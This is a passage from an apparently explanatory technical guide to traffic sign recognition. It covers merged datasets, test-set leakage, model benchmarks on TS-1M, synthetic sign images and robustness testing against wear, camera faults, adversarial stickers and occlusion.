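Datasets with more images per category tend to cover fewer categories. GTSRB averages about 1,200 images for each of its 43 categories, while the Slovenian dataset averages 66 for each of its 200. Even in MTSD, which averages 659 images per category, some categories have only a handful of usable images.

Papers can report different numbers of categories for the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues list 106 for the Russian dataset, apparently because the other 99 that Konushin and colleagues tested have no training images.

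Of the 22 datasets, 21 cover a single country, and none of those countries is in Africa or Oceania. TS-1M adds images from other online sources, including some from Africa. A team planning to sell cars in Kenya or Australia would still have to check what the merged data contain for that country.

Country labels need checking too. Zhao and colleagues list one small dataset as British, but the collection they cite for it is titled "British Columbia traffic signs", so its signs are Canadian. A dataset they list as German is named after Carla, a driving simulator, so its images are probably not photographs.

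### Matching labels across countries

A team that merges datasets has to decide which categories are the same. Half of the 22 datasets don't name their categories, so someone has to work out from the images what each code means.

One option is to keep only the signs that most countries share. *TSCLIP* (2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, reduced ten regional datasets to 46 common categories. Even these signs vary in appearance. For example, China and America each have their own design for the no-overtaking sign. This approach gives clean comparisons between countries, but it drops the signs that only a few countries use.

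For TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues kept 454 categories: 111 restrictions, 91 prohibitions, 124 warnings, 127 guidance signs and one category for everything else. They merged categories with the same meaning but separated any that differed in number, direction, type of vehicle or function. Limits of 30 and 40 are therefore separate categories, as are no parking and no stopping. The team checked the definitions of all 454 categories by hand, but individual images may still have wrong labels from their original datasets.

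Merging signs by meaning, for example into a single no-overtaking category, leads directly to the right driving rule, but the classifier has to learn several unrelated pictures under one name. If one country supplies few of the images, the classifier can fail on that country's version with little effect on the category's score. Storing the country with each label lets a team score the versions separately. It also preserves the unit of a speed limit, since 50 on an American sign means 50 miles per hour.

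### Keeping copies out of the test set

When the same sign ends up in both the training set and the test set, engineers call it data leakage, and it makes the score too high.

Zhao and colleagues expanded their collection by about 30%, from roughly 975,000 images to 1,267,558, by adding altered copies of existing ones. They changed the geometry of 40% of the copies, for example by rotating or rescaling the sign, changed the brightness, contrast or saturation of another 40%, and added blur or noise to the rest. They ruled out changes that would alter a sign's meaning, such as mirroring a left-turn sign. To prevent leakage between the training and test sets, they put each original and all its copies in the same set, which gave 1,033,947 images for training and 233,611 for testing.

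Frames from the same video may also be divided between the training and test sets. The GTSRB organisers kept all 30 images of a sign in the same set, but Zhao and colleagues don't report doing this when they split the merged data. If they split the frames at random, with 18% going to the test set, then for each German test image, about 24 of the other 29 images of the same sign would be in the training set. Scores on the main TS-1M test may therefore be somewhat too high.

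Public collections also overlap. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, note that the European Dataset already includes GTSRB, so a team that merged the two would have many German images twice. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, the team should search for near-identical images across sources and, where it has coordinates, group images by the sign's location.

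### What 19 models scored on TS-1M

Zhao and colleagues took 19 models already trained on other images and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on the signs in TS-1M. Ten had first been trained on labelled photographs and five on unlabelled ones, for example by filling in hidden patches. The other four were vision-language models. One of these, CLIP, was trained on pictures and captions to convert both into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and caption match. To classify a sign, CLIP compares its image with a short text for each of the 454 categories and picks the closest match.

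The table shows six of the models. "Rarest" covers categories with fewer than 40 test images, and "small" covers crops under 30 by 30 pixels. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Macro-recall | Accuracy, rarest | Accuracy, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (older standard network) | 92.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (small and fast) | 92.7 | 86.5 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
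| ConvNeXt (newer network) | 94.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| SimMIM (unlabelled pretraining) | 94.0 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 94.1 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 95.3 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 have nearly the same overall accuracy, but MobileNetV3 is three points worse on the rarest categories. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would pick MobileNetV3 because it needs less compute, and would miss this gap.

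CLIP makes 37% fewer errors than ResNet50 overall and 56% fewer on the rarest categories. But its macro-recall is no better than ConvNeXt's, and it does better on the rarest categories than on the average category, so something other than rarity causes many of its remaining errors. Similar-looking categories are a plausible cause, but Zhao and colleagues don't break down the errors that way.

The "rarest" signs are also rare only relative to the other categories. Zhao and colleagues used the same split in every category, so one with 40 test images has about 177 training images, including altered copies. The result is therefore weak evidence about signs with three examples or none. The rare-sign test also contains only rare signs, so it can't measure how often a model mistakes a common sign for a rare one.

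The small crops are a fair test of distant signs, since the 0.75 m sign in the earlier camera example is less than 30 pixels wide beyond 50 m. But Zhao and colleagues selected them by size alone, so they can include sharp images but not large, badly blurred ones.

CLIP is fast enough to be practical. On a high-end graphics card, it processed 294 images a second, compared with 434 for ResNet50 and only 8 for LLaVA. A car's computer would be slower.

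These tests used signs that were already cropped from the images, as the GTSRB contest did, so the scores don't measure how many signs a car would miss. The four vision-language models also date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones may do better. Zhao and colleagues drove a test car along 1.4 km of campus roads and placed 34 signs on a map with CLIP's labels, but this demonstration was too small to estimate an error rate.

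### Reading signs in a country left out of training

To test foreign signs, Zhao and colleagues chose ten target datasets and trained every model again for each one. For a national dataset such as GTSRB, they removed that dataset and all other images from the same country from the training data. For the worldwide MTSD, they removed only that dataset. Removing whole countries avoids the problem of sister frames.

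| Country left out | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| China | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Turkey | 90.2 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Average of all ten targets | 89.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 |

CLIP came first on nine of the ten targets, all except Germany. CLIP's lead over ConvNeXt was 11 points in Poland but only 0.3 in the United States, so the average is a poor guide to what to expect in a particular country. The average also gives larger test sets more weight.

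These scores are encouraging, but the test is easier than it sounds because the training data still include countries with similar signs. When Germany is left out, the data include Belgium, Poland and Slovenia, whose signs follow the same treaty, and when the United States is left out, they include Canada. A team should expect lower scores in a country whose signs are unlike those of any country in the data.

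Zhao and colleagues also don't report how the same models score on each target when its country is included in training, so it's unclear how much leaving it out lowers the score. They could remove a country only from their own training data, and CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures that may have included signs from that country.

### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning

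CLIP's earlier training was not enough for it to name road signs reliably. In a zero-shot test, in which a model gets no training examples for the task, CLIP chose the right one of 454 category names for only 6.6% of images. This was better than the roughly 0.2% expected from random guessing, but far too low for driving. Adding a description of each sign's usual setting and the rule it expresses raised the score to 9.7%. The best zero-shot score, from a model called BLIP, was 17.5%.

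After fine-tuning, CLIP scored over 95%. Its earlier training probably gave it useful visual features to start from, but it needed labelled signs to connect those features to the right names. A team that chooses this kind of model still has to collect data.

Descriptions help if the model has trained with them. LLaVA reached 97.0%, the highest score in the study, with descriptions in both training and testing, and 94.1% without them. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on category names alone and added descriptions only at test time, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. A team that rewrites its category texts should therefore retrain the model, or at least test it again.

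### Making rare images count for more

The cheapest remedy for a scarce category is to show its images to the classifier more often, which is called resampling. Reweighting has a similar effect by multiplying the penalty for errors on rare signs. A common choice of weight for category $k$, with $N$ training images in total, is

$$w_k=\frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

If the 1,000 signs in the invented test were training images, each image of a "limit 50" sign would get a weight of 0.33 and each ford image a weight of 40. One ford image would then count as much as 120 "limit 50" images. This weighting stops the common categories from dominating training, but it also gives a mislabelled ford image the same extra influence.

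Li and colleagues object that these methods add no information. If all five ford images show a clean sign in sunshine, the classifier can't learn from repeated copies what the sign looks like at dusk, and it may memorise the five pictures. Resampling is most useful when a category has a few hundred varied images among thousands of others. It is also easy enough to try first, as a baseline for the more demanding remedies.

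### Making signs from official designs

Governments publish the design of every standard sign, so a team can generate images of a sign it has never photographed. The simplest method, described in *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020), is to distort the official picture and paste it onto a background photograph. The software records where it places each sign, so nobody has to label the images by hand, and it can make the same number of images for every category. But clean pasted signs are too easy to recognize, and a network may learn to rely on the pasted edges.

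Konushin and colleagues used neural networks to blend the pasted signs into the scene. For the 99 Russian categories without real training images, recall rose from zero to 69.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 88.9% to 92.8%. A classifier designed to treat rare signs separately reached 76.3% recall on those categories and 94.1% overall accuracy. Recall on the common signs barely changed.

The synthetic signs helped as a supplement to real images but could not replace them. When the same researchers trained only on synthetic images, their best overall accuracy was about 74%. The synthetic signs also helped the detector much less than the classifier. On rare signs, the detector's score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 85.9 to 86.8 out of 100, presumably because unfamiliar signs still look enough like other signs to be detected.

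Sielemann and colleagues rendered whole signs in three dimensions. They trained a network on more than 200 worn signs to add dirt, scratches and fading to the official designs, then placed the signs in 327 lighting environments and simulated the flaws of a real camera. They produced 500 images for each of 211 German sign categories, including signs introduced in 2020.

They then trained the same type of classifier on different datasets and tested it on real images from the 43 GTSRB categories. Accuracy was 99.9% with real training images, 98.3% with their synthetic ones, and 76.4% with CATERED, an older synthetic dataset made with the Carla simulator. The researchers think their images probably worked better than CATERED because they show realistic wear, but they didn't test that separately.

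An accuracy of 98.3% means 17 errors per 1,000 images, compared with one at 99.9%. The gap can be much wider. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), models trained on synthetic versions of seven German sign categories lost up to 14% of their accuracy on real images. Some of those models had also trained on deliberately altered signs, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole loss. Both comparisons use common signs because real test images exist for them. Measuring the gap for a rare sign would require photographing real examples of it.

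Li and colleagues, who work on digital maps at Alibaba, repaint the sign in a real road photograph. Their software outlines the existing sign, measures its colours and estimates the camera's viewing angle. It then gives an image generator three inputs: text stating the new sign's type and number, the official design in the measured colours, and the same design tilted to match the photograph. The new sign keeps the old one's lighting, viewpoint and background. The researchers trained the generator to reconstruct the signs originally in the photographs, so they didn't have to prepare pairs of images by hand.

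The biggest danger with generated images is a wrong digit. If the generator draws a 10 on a sign labeled 100, the classifier learns to read 10 as 100, which Li and colleagues consider worse than having no image. Text-reading software found the correct characters on 91.1% of their generated signs, compared with 44.2% for a much larger general-purpose image generator. About one in eleven of their signs had a mismatch, though some of these may be errors by the text reader. A team can run the same check and discard every mismatched image before training.

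Adding these images to the Chinese TT100K dataset multiplied a detector's average precision on rare categories by between 1.23 and 7.40. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, and it can't exceed 100%. The largest gain came when the detector had only 10% of the real data. Its score before that gain must have been at most about 13.5%, because 7.4 times a higher score would exceed 100%, so it barely worked without the added images. The 7.40 figure is therefore good evidence for a team with almost no real images, but weaker evidence for one that already has a reasonable collection.

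Synthetic images are more useful for training than for testing. Sielemann and colleagues warn that test data must meet a much higher standard, because a score on rendered signs has to predict the score on real ones. A team with only ten real photographs of a rare sign may do better to train mostly on synthetic images and save the photographs for testing.

### Searching the fleet's recordings

A carmaker with many cars on the road has probably recorded most rare signs, but it is hard to find them among millions of common ones without paying people to label everything.

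Jaghouar and colleagues, some of them at the driving-software company Zenseact, tested a simple way to find rare categories of sign in the Mapillary data. They gave a classifier one example of each of the 25 rarest categories and put the remaining examples in a pool of 38,284 signs that they treated as unlabelled. For each rare category, the classifier ranked the whole pool by the probability it assigned to that category. The researchers labelled the top 50, added them to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

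The first round found an average of 22 new examples per category. Random selection and the usual method of labelling the images the classifier is least certain about each found fewer than five. After three rounds, the researchers had labelled 3,750 images, about a tenth of the pool, and the F1 score on the rare categories had risen from 0.17 to 0.72.

The search worked even though the classifier rarely gave a rare sign a high probability. For one category, 16 of the top 20 images were correct, yet none had a probability above 10%, so a system that saved only confident detections would have discarded them. A classifier trained on one example of a sign among thousands of other signs learns to give that category a low probability for every image. But the probability is still highest for images that resemble the example, so ranking images by probability is still useful.

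For the five categories the researchers tried, starting the search from one synthetic image worked about as well as starting from a real one. A team could therefore begin searching for a new sign as soon as the government publishes its design.

The result is limited because each rare category had only two or three images for measuring the F1 score. The pool also consisted of neatly cropped signs, whereas a real fleet's detector has to find the signs first. The gains levelled off after two rounds because the pool had almost no rare signs left.

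A fleet of cars can keep supplying new images of rare signs. If 10,000 cars each pass 50 signs a day, and one sign in 10,000 belongs to the wanted category, the fleet passes such signs 50 times a day. Each car can rank its own images and upload only the best candidates, which leaves people a manageable number to check. But cars that follow the same routes may send images of the same few signs every day, so the team should count physical signs by location and keep all images of each sign on the same side of the split between training and test data.

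## Testing on worn, blurred and altered signs

Most photographs in a sign dataset show clean signs in good light, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system can read a faded sign at dusk. Testers therefore degrade images in controlled steps and record when the system starts to misread them.

### Sign, scene and camera

An image can be poor because of the sign, the scene or the camera. A faded sign is hard for every car to read, low sun makes many signs hard to read for an hour, and dirt on a lens affects one car's view of every sign. Software can imitate some of these problems much better than others.

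| Source | Examples | Easy to simulate | Hard to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Fading, dents, rust, graffiti, worn reflective coating | Even loss of colour or contrast | Rust, cracks, reflection of headlights |
| Scene | Night, glare, fog, rain, snow | Even fog | Headlights at night, glare, snow stuck to the sign |
| Camera | Blur, noise, dirt, dead pixels, flicker | Blur, dead pixels, loss of colour | Dirt or ice on the lens, flicker |

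Several camera faults are easy because they act directly on the image. To imitate a dead pixel, software sets one pixel to black.

Even fog is also fairly easy, because it follows a simple formula. If $J$ is the colour of the sign in clear air, $A$ the colour of the fog, $Z$ the distance and $\beta$ the density of the fog, the camera records

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta Z}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta Z})$$

Fog multiplies the contrast between a sign's digits and their background by $e^{-\beta Z}$, where $Z$ is the distance to the sign and $\beta$ increases with the density of the fog. In fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 100 m, a sign keeps 22% at 50 m and 47% at 25 m. A tester can therefore state the severity of the fog in metres of visibility, although the formula leaves out the glow of the car's own headlights.

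Night is much harder to simulate. Road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light from the headlights back towards the car. A sign in good condition may be the brightest thing in the picture, while a worn one is nearly black. Darkening a daytime photograph dims both by the same amount, so it doesn't reproduce this difference.

In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) assessed the daytime and night-time condition of signs in Columbia, Missouri. They used a laser scanner to estimate how well each sign reflected light, and vision-language models to describe its legibility, colour, shape and surroundings from daytime photographs. Their system flagged 68 of 462 signs, about one in seven, for immediate replacement because the signs reflected too little light. This is an estimate from one city, but it suggests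 that daytime tests alone could miss a common defect.

The evidence for the daytime half of the system is weaker. The two best models' descriptions scored 0.67 to 0.76 for similarity to the reference descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores measure how alike the texts are, not how often a model judged a sign's condition correctly. Damaged signs were also scarce. The researchers collected 89 themselves, took 317 from a public dataset and made 300 more by editing photographs of good signs. Some of the edits were crude, such as inverting a sign's colours to represent severe chemical damage.

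### Why LED signs flicker

An electronic sign looks steady to a driver, but its LEDs usually switch on and off many times a second. A camera with a short exposure can photograph the sign while they are off.

For example, an LED sign might run at 100 cycles a second and light up for 2 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. In bright sunshine, the camera might expose each frame for 1 millisecond. The exposure overlaps the lit period only if it starts within a window of 2 + 1 = 3 milliseconds in each cycle, so a frame has a 30% chance of catching any of the sign's light. If different parts of the sign light up at different moments, the frame may show only part of a digit.

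Taking more frames doesn't necessarily help. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes one every 40 milliseconds, which is exactly four cycles of this sign. Every frame falls at the same point in the cycle, so the sign can appear dark in all of them as the car approaches. If the sign ran at 90 cycles a second and were lit for the same share of each cycle, the timing would shift from frame to frame, and at least one frame in five would record some light.

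An exposure of 10 milliseconds would cover a full cycle, but it lets in ten times as much sunlight, so some car cameras use less sensitive pixels for the long exposure. It also adds motion blur. At 100 km/h the car moves 28 cm in that time. With the earlier example's focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 15 m ahead and 5 m to the side would smear across about 13 pixels.

To reproduce flicker properly, testers need video of real electronic signs or a simulator that models both the sign's cycle and the camera's exposure. Editing single photographs isn't enough, because the timing between frames matters.

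### A graded test

In a graded test, a team degrades the same clean images in one way at a time and plots accuracy at each level of severity. The curve shows whether accuracy declines slowly or drops sharply at a certain severity, which the team can compare with its requirement.

Researchers at Georgia Tech released CURE-TSR, an early large dataset of this kind, in 2017. It has more than two million real and simulated images of 14 types of sign, with 12 types of degradation at five levels of severity. The researchers found that the classifiers of the time lost the most accuracy when a degradation destroyed or displaced details in the image.

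Comparing dozens of curves is awkward, so researchers often reduce them to a mean corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced this measure in 2019 for ordinary photographs. If $E_{s,c}$ is a classifier's error rate on degradation $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}$ is that of a fixed reference classifier, then

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}\qquad mCE=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

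where $C$ is the number of degradations. Dividing by the reference classifier's errors prevents the hardest degradation from dominating the average. In this invented example, each cell gives the error rates at three severities.

| Degradation | New classifier (%) | Reference (%) | $CE_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2, 6, 22 | 4, 14, 42 | 30/60 = 50% |
| Darkness | 1, 3, 8 | 2, 4, 10 | 12/16 = 75% |
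| Fading | 3, 9, 30 | 2, 6, 27 | 42/35 = 120% |

The mean corruption error is 82%, so the new classifier is better than the reference on average. But it is worse on faded signs, and a team that looked only at the mean would miss this.

The measure also gives every severity equal weight, although severely faded signs are rare. Suppose 90% of the signs on a route are in good condition, 7% are faded to level 1, 2% to level 2 and 1% to level 3. If the new classifier misreads 1% of the good signs, its overall error rate is 1.59%, and the most faded 1% of signs account for almost a fifth of its errors. Inspections like the one in Missouri could measure these shares on real roads.

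More recent tests vary in scope. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. A group at the University of Florence tested many levels of camera failure, which came closer to the range of CURE-TSR, but reported accuracy instead of mean corruption error.

### When the camera fails

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (2022), Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues simulated 13 kinds of camera failure, including blur, noise, dead pixels, wrong brightness, a broken lens, and dirt, rain or ice on the lens. They varied the settings to produce 103 versions of each image in a German, a Belgian and an Italian dataset. They then compared classifiers that used one image of a sign with classifiers that combined three.

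On clean images, the best single-image classifiers scored 99.4% on German signs, 99.7% on Belgian signs and 96.0% on Italian signs. Combining three images raised every score to 100%. On the German dataset, it also gave perfect scores under six of the failures, including blur, dirt and dead pixels. But broken lenses, ice, noise and extreme brightness still caused many errors. The researchers had altered all three images in the same way, so a scratch that hid the important part of the sign in one image could easily hide it in the other two.

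In a follow-up, *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) added the degraded images to the training data, a technique called data augmentation. They compared the resulting classifiers with ordinary ones trained on clean images that were only shifted and rescaled.

The brightness test shows why a curve is more useful than a single score. The researchers set normal brightness to 1 and varied it from 0.1, almost black, to 15, almost white. Ordinary classifiers performed well between 0.3 and 1.5 but failed badly outside that range. Augmentation largely fixed the errors on dark images. On very bright images, accuracy for the Belgian and Italian signs still fell sharply, though much less than without augmentation.

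A likely reason is that overexposure destroys more information than underexposure. Multiplying pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 by 0.1 leaves about 26 distinct levels, which a network can learn to use. Multiplying them by 10 turns every value above 25 pure white, so any digit brighter than that disappears into its background. A team that finds this pattern should adjust the camera's exposure before collecting more training images.

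The effects of noise were larger. One ordinary network's accuracy on German signs fell to the level of random guessing at a noise level of 0.6, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 5 (worst). With augmentation, accuracy stayed above 90% at noise levels below 1.

Augmentation also reduced errors on clean images, from 82 to none out of 12,570 German signs and from 46 to 9 out of 1,159 Italian ones, even though extra robustness often lowers accuracy on clean images. But the augmented classifiers trained on 104 versions of each image for the same number of passes through the data, so they had about 104 times as much training, which may explain part of the gain.

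These scores probably overstate how well a real car would read damaged signs. The researchers sorted all signs into only eight or nine broad categories, mostly by shape and colour, so a classifier that confused a 60 with an 80 would probably still be scored as correct. They also used the same pictures of dirt, ice and scratches in training and testing, whereas a real car will encounter patterns of dirt that were not in its training pictures.

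The test was harsher than reality in one respect, because the researchers laid the dirt over a cropped image of the sign. On a real lens, a speck stays in one place while the sign moves across the picture, so the speck may hide the sign in only a few frames. A more realistic test would add the same speck to every full frame of a video and score each encounter with a sign once.

### Natural wear and the worst case

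No simple formula describes rust, cracks and peeling paint, so in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate them. They collected 2,272 images of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, but had no before-and-after pairs of the same sign.

The researchers trained one part of the network to summarise the damage on a sign as a short list of numbers, and another to apply that damage to a clean sign. They trained a third part to distinguish the results from real photographs, which pushed the network to generate realistic damage. To keep the sign itself unchanged, they penalised the network if it could not convert the damaged image back into the original. In a survey, 32 people gave real signs an average realism rating of 4.2 out of 5, and generated signs 3.7.

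The researchers then searched the possible damage patterns for ones that would make a particular classifier misread a sign. They tested eight classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B7, MobileNet, ViT-B, Swin-B and MaxViT-T. They trained each one separately on a mixed set of 14 sign categories and on a German set of ten. The table shows average error rates.

| Signs | Mixed set | German set |
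|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| Damage chosen to fool a different classifier | 45–64% | 28–41% |
| Damage chosen to fool the same classifier | 91.4% | 93.3% |

The 9.6% is the average of the eight published figures. The paper prints 15.23%, which doesn't match them.

The error rates above 90% come from damage that the researchers chose because it caused errors. Rust doesn't form that way, so these rates don't measure how often a car will misread worn signs. A better guide is the error rate on photographs of real damaged signs, which was about 10% for an ordinary classifier (it was right 90.1% of the time). The worst-case figures show that plausible-looking damage can cause an error, even though most damage doesn't.

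On real damaged signs, training with common corruptions such as blur and noise raised accuracy to 93.4%. Training with generated damage raised it to 95.4%, with about half as many errors as training without augmentation. Realistic damage beat simple corruptions by only two points, or ten signs in every 500, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own signs before adopting the more complicated method.

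### Stickers in the laboratory and on the road

People can also alter signs on purpose. In laboratory studies, researchers use stickers, shadows or projected light to make a classifier misread a sign that people can still recognise. Irshad and colleagues found that earlier methods using laser light, shadows and reflected light caused average error rates of 60% to 87% on their classifiers. As with the generated damage, the researchers tailored each image to the classifier they tested.

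A car on sale is much harder to attack, because an outsider usually doesn't know which sign-recognition model it uses. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of published attacks on four car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. The results varied by car model and sign type, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than they had against laboratory models in earlier papers.

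Researchers at UC Irvine were the first to demonstrate that multicoloured stickers can trick the sign recognition in consumer vehicles (UC Irvine, 2025). In some cases an attack succeeded every time, but the researchers also found that success on a laboratory model is a poor predictor of success on the road. They tested only on sunny afternoons and with two types of sign, so the success rate could be different at night or for other signs.

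The researchers also found that commercial systems, after detecting a sign, commonly keep its reading active until the car has passed the sign's position, even if the camera can no longer recognise it. This makes it harder to hide a sign from the car.

An altered stop sign might go undetected in 95% of camera frames. If the sign is in view for 50 frames and each frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing it in all of them would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Counting frames in a laboratory test would give the attack a 95% success rate, although a car that remembers earlier detections would detect the sign in 92% of encounters. Successive frames are similar, so the real chance of missing the sign would lie between 8% and 95%.

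Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If the system mistakes a sticker for a stop sign in only 5% of frames, the same calculation gives a 92% chance that it makes this mistake at least once and then remembers the false sign. Designers can require several matching frames before the system stores a sign, but then it will also miss more real signs that are visible only briefly.

With ordinary problems too, memory helps when an LED sign flickers or glare briefly hides a sign, but not when a sign is so faded that the system never reads it. A team therefore has to test the whole system over complete encounters, as well as the classifier on single images, for both deliberate and natural damage.

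### Cleaning up the image first

A team can also try to repair the image before classifying it, instead of training the classifier on damaged signs. Irshad and colleagues tested two repair methods on the damage they had chosen to fool the classifier. One adds noise to the image and uses an image generator to remove both the noise and the damage, and the other learns to reconstruct small areas of the image.

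| Accuracy (%) | Mixed set, clean | Mixed set, damaged | German set, clean | German set, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.2 | 3.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Image generator | 91.7 | 52.5 | 86.4 | 48.5 |
| Local reconstruction | 95.7 | 39.1 | 90.0 | 47.9 |

Repair made many of the damaged signs readable but made clean ones harder to read. On the German set, the image generator lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on clean signs and raised it by 48.2 on damaged ones. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if at least 22% of all signs had this worst-case damage. Local reconstruction on the mixed set breaks even at 1.4%, so the break-even share depends heavily on the method and data.

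A generator may also turn an unclear digit into a sharp but wrong one, and the classifier would then misread the number with high confidence. A team that repairs images should also run the classifier on the originals and treat any disagreement between the two readings as a warning.

A detector for bad images could limit these losses by sending only suspect images for repair. Atif and colleagues plan a related system that discards images too damaged for the classifier to read. Discarding them would prevent some wrong readings, but a faulty camera may make every image unusable, and the car would then need another way to find the speed limit.

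### Training with descriptions of signs

A person can recognise a stop sign's red octagon even in deep shade. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tried to give a small classifier similar knowledge through text. Their method, LAMDA, uses a vision-language model to write descriptions of each sign category, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." A separate text model converts the descriptions and category names into lists of numbers, which stay fixed.

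During training, the classifier is penalised for choosing the wrong category, as usual. LAMDA adds two more penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{description}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}$$

The description penalty pushes the image's features towards the description of the correct sign and away from the others. The name penalty teaches the classifier which categories have similar names, so it doesn't treat every wrong answer as equally wrong. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strengths of the two penalties, and the researchers got the best overall results with both set to 1. After training, they remove the text part, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

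They trained four networks on clean images only, then tested them on images with shadows, natural light and stickers designed to cause errors. The table shows accuracy with and without LAMDA for the two conditions with the largest gains.

| Network | Shadow, German signs | Natural light, American signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4 → 73.9% | 48.4 → 50.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7 → 65.9% | 42.3 → 55.5% |
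| Swin-T | 71.1 → 74.4% | 40.8 → 52.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1 → 76.3% | 43.3 → 44.7% |

The best gains were 12.5 points under shadow and 13.2 under natural light, though some networks gained less than two points. LAMDA is therefore a useful addition to training but does not solve the problem, because every network still misread about a quarter or more of these images after the improvement.

The content of the descriptions seems to matter. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text and retrained ResNet-18, its accuracy under shadow fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. The gain therefore probably did not come merely from the extra penalties.

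The researchers designed the altered images to fool two networks other than the ones they were testing, so an attacker who targeted a LAMDA classifier directly might succeed more often. They also left out adversarial training, the common defence of training on such altered images, because they wanted to compare methods that use only clean data.

With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99% on clean German signs, above the 99.71% record on the GTSRB results page. Two of them scored 96% without it. The improvement may be real, but leakage between training and test images can also produce scores this high, so another group should check the result.

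In a small test with a real sign, LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. The 16 readings came from four networks, each classifying one altered speed limit sign at four distances. The greatest distance was 4.6 m, but a car has to read signs from tens of metres away.

### Does robustness carry over?

No team can train on every kind of damage, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with others. To test this on the Italian signs, Atif and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 13 camera failures, using only clean images and images with that failure. They then compared the lowest accuracy under each failure.

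For 12 of the 13 failures, training on images with that same failure helped most. Training on dirty images raised the lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74% to 96%. The exception was condensation, where training on broken lenses helped more. Training on broken lenses also raised accuracy on clean images by 3.2 points, almost as much as training on all 13 failures together. Training on one failure can therefore improve accuracy on other kinds of images, but a team can't assume it will for a given pair of failures.

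MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that a defence can make other problems worse. They compared LAMDA with nine older defences, each of which reduced accuracy in at least one test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-18 on German signs.

| Defence | Clean | Stickers | Shadow | Natural light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the image | −1.8 | +8.7 | −11.8 | −4.6 |
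| Blur and noise in training | −3.2 | −6.1 | −12.6 | −7.1 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.0 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +4.4 | +12.5 | +3.6 |

JPEG compression beats LAMDA on stickers, so a team that tested only stickers would choose it and lose almost 12 points under shadow. Compression discards fine detail, which may disrupt a carefully designed sticker, but the classifier needs that detail when a shadow has already reduced the contrast.

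Training with blur and noise lowered every score here, whereas training with common corruptions improved accuracy on real worn signs in the experiment by Irshad and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, images and mixtures of corruptions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that training with blur and noise doesn't always help.

The most direct way to check whether robustness carries over to new kinds of degradation is to leave one kind out of training and test on it, then repeat this for each of the others. If accuracy on snow is high only when the training data included snow, the classifier has probably learned that particular simulation of snow. The team should also set aside some photographs of real damaged signs for the final test, because a classifier can become robust to every simulated fault and still fail on a rusty sign.

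## Testing on partly hidden signs

Occlusion occurs when an object, such as a branch or a parked lorry, hides part of a sign. The rest of the sign stays sharp, unlike with fading or blur, which weaken the whole image. How much occlusion affects sign reading depends mostly on which part is hidden and whether the camera gets a clear view at some point during the approach.

### Why the hidden share is a poor measure

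Grading occlusion by the share of a sign's face that is hidden can mislead, because covering a small part can make the sign unreadable. The 60 sign from the earlier camera example is 0.75 m wide, with digits a third of its height. Each digit fills a rectangle about 25 cm tall and 15 cm wide, or roughly 8% of the face. If a leaf covers the 6, the image shows a red-bordered circle with a 0 on the right, which fits nine limits, from 10 to 90. No classifier can recover the number from that image, so the best it can do is guess the most common of the nine.

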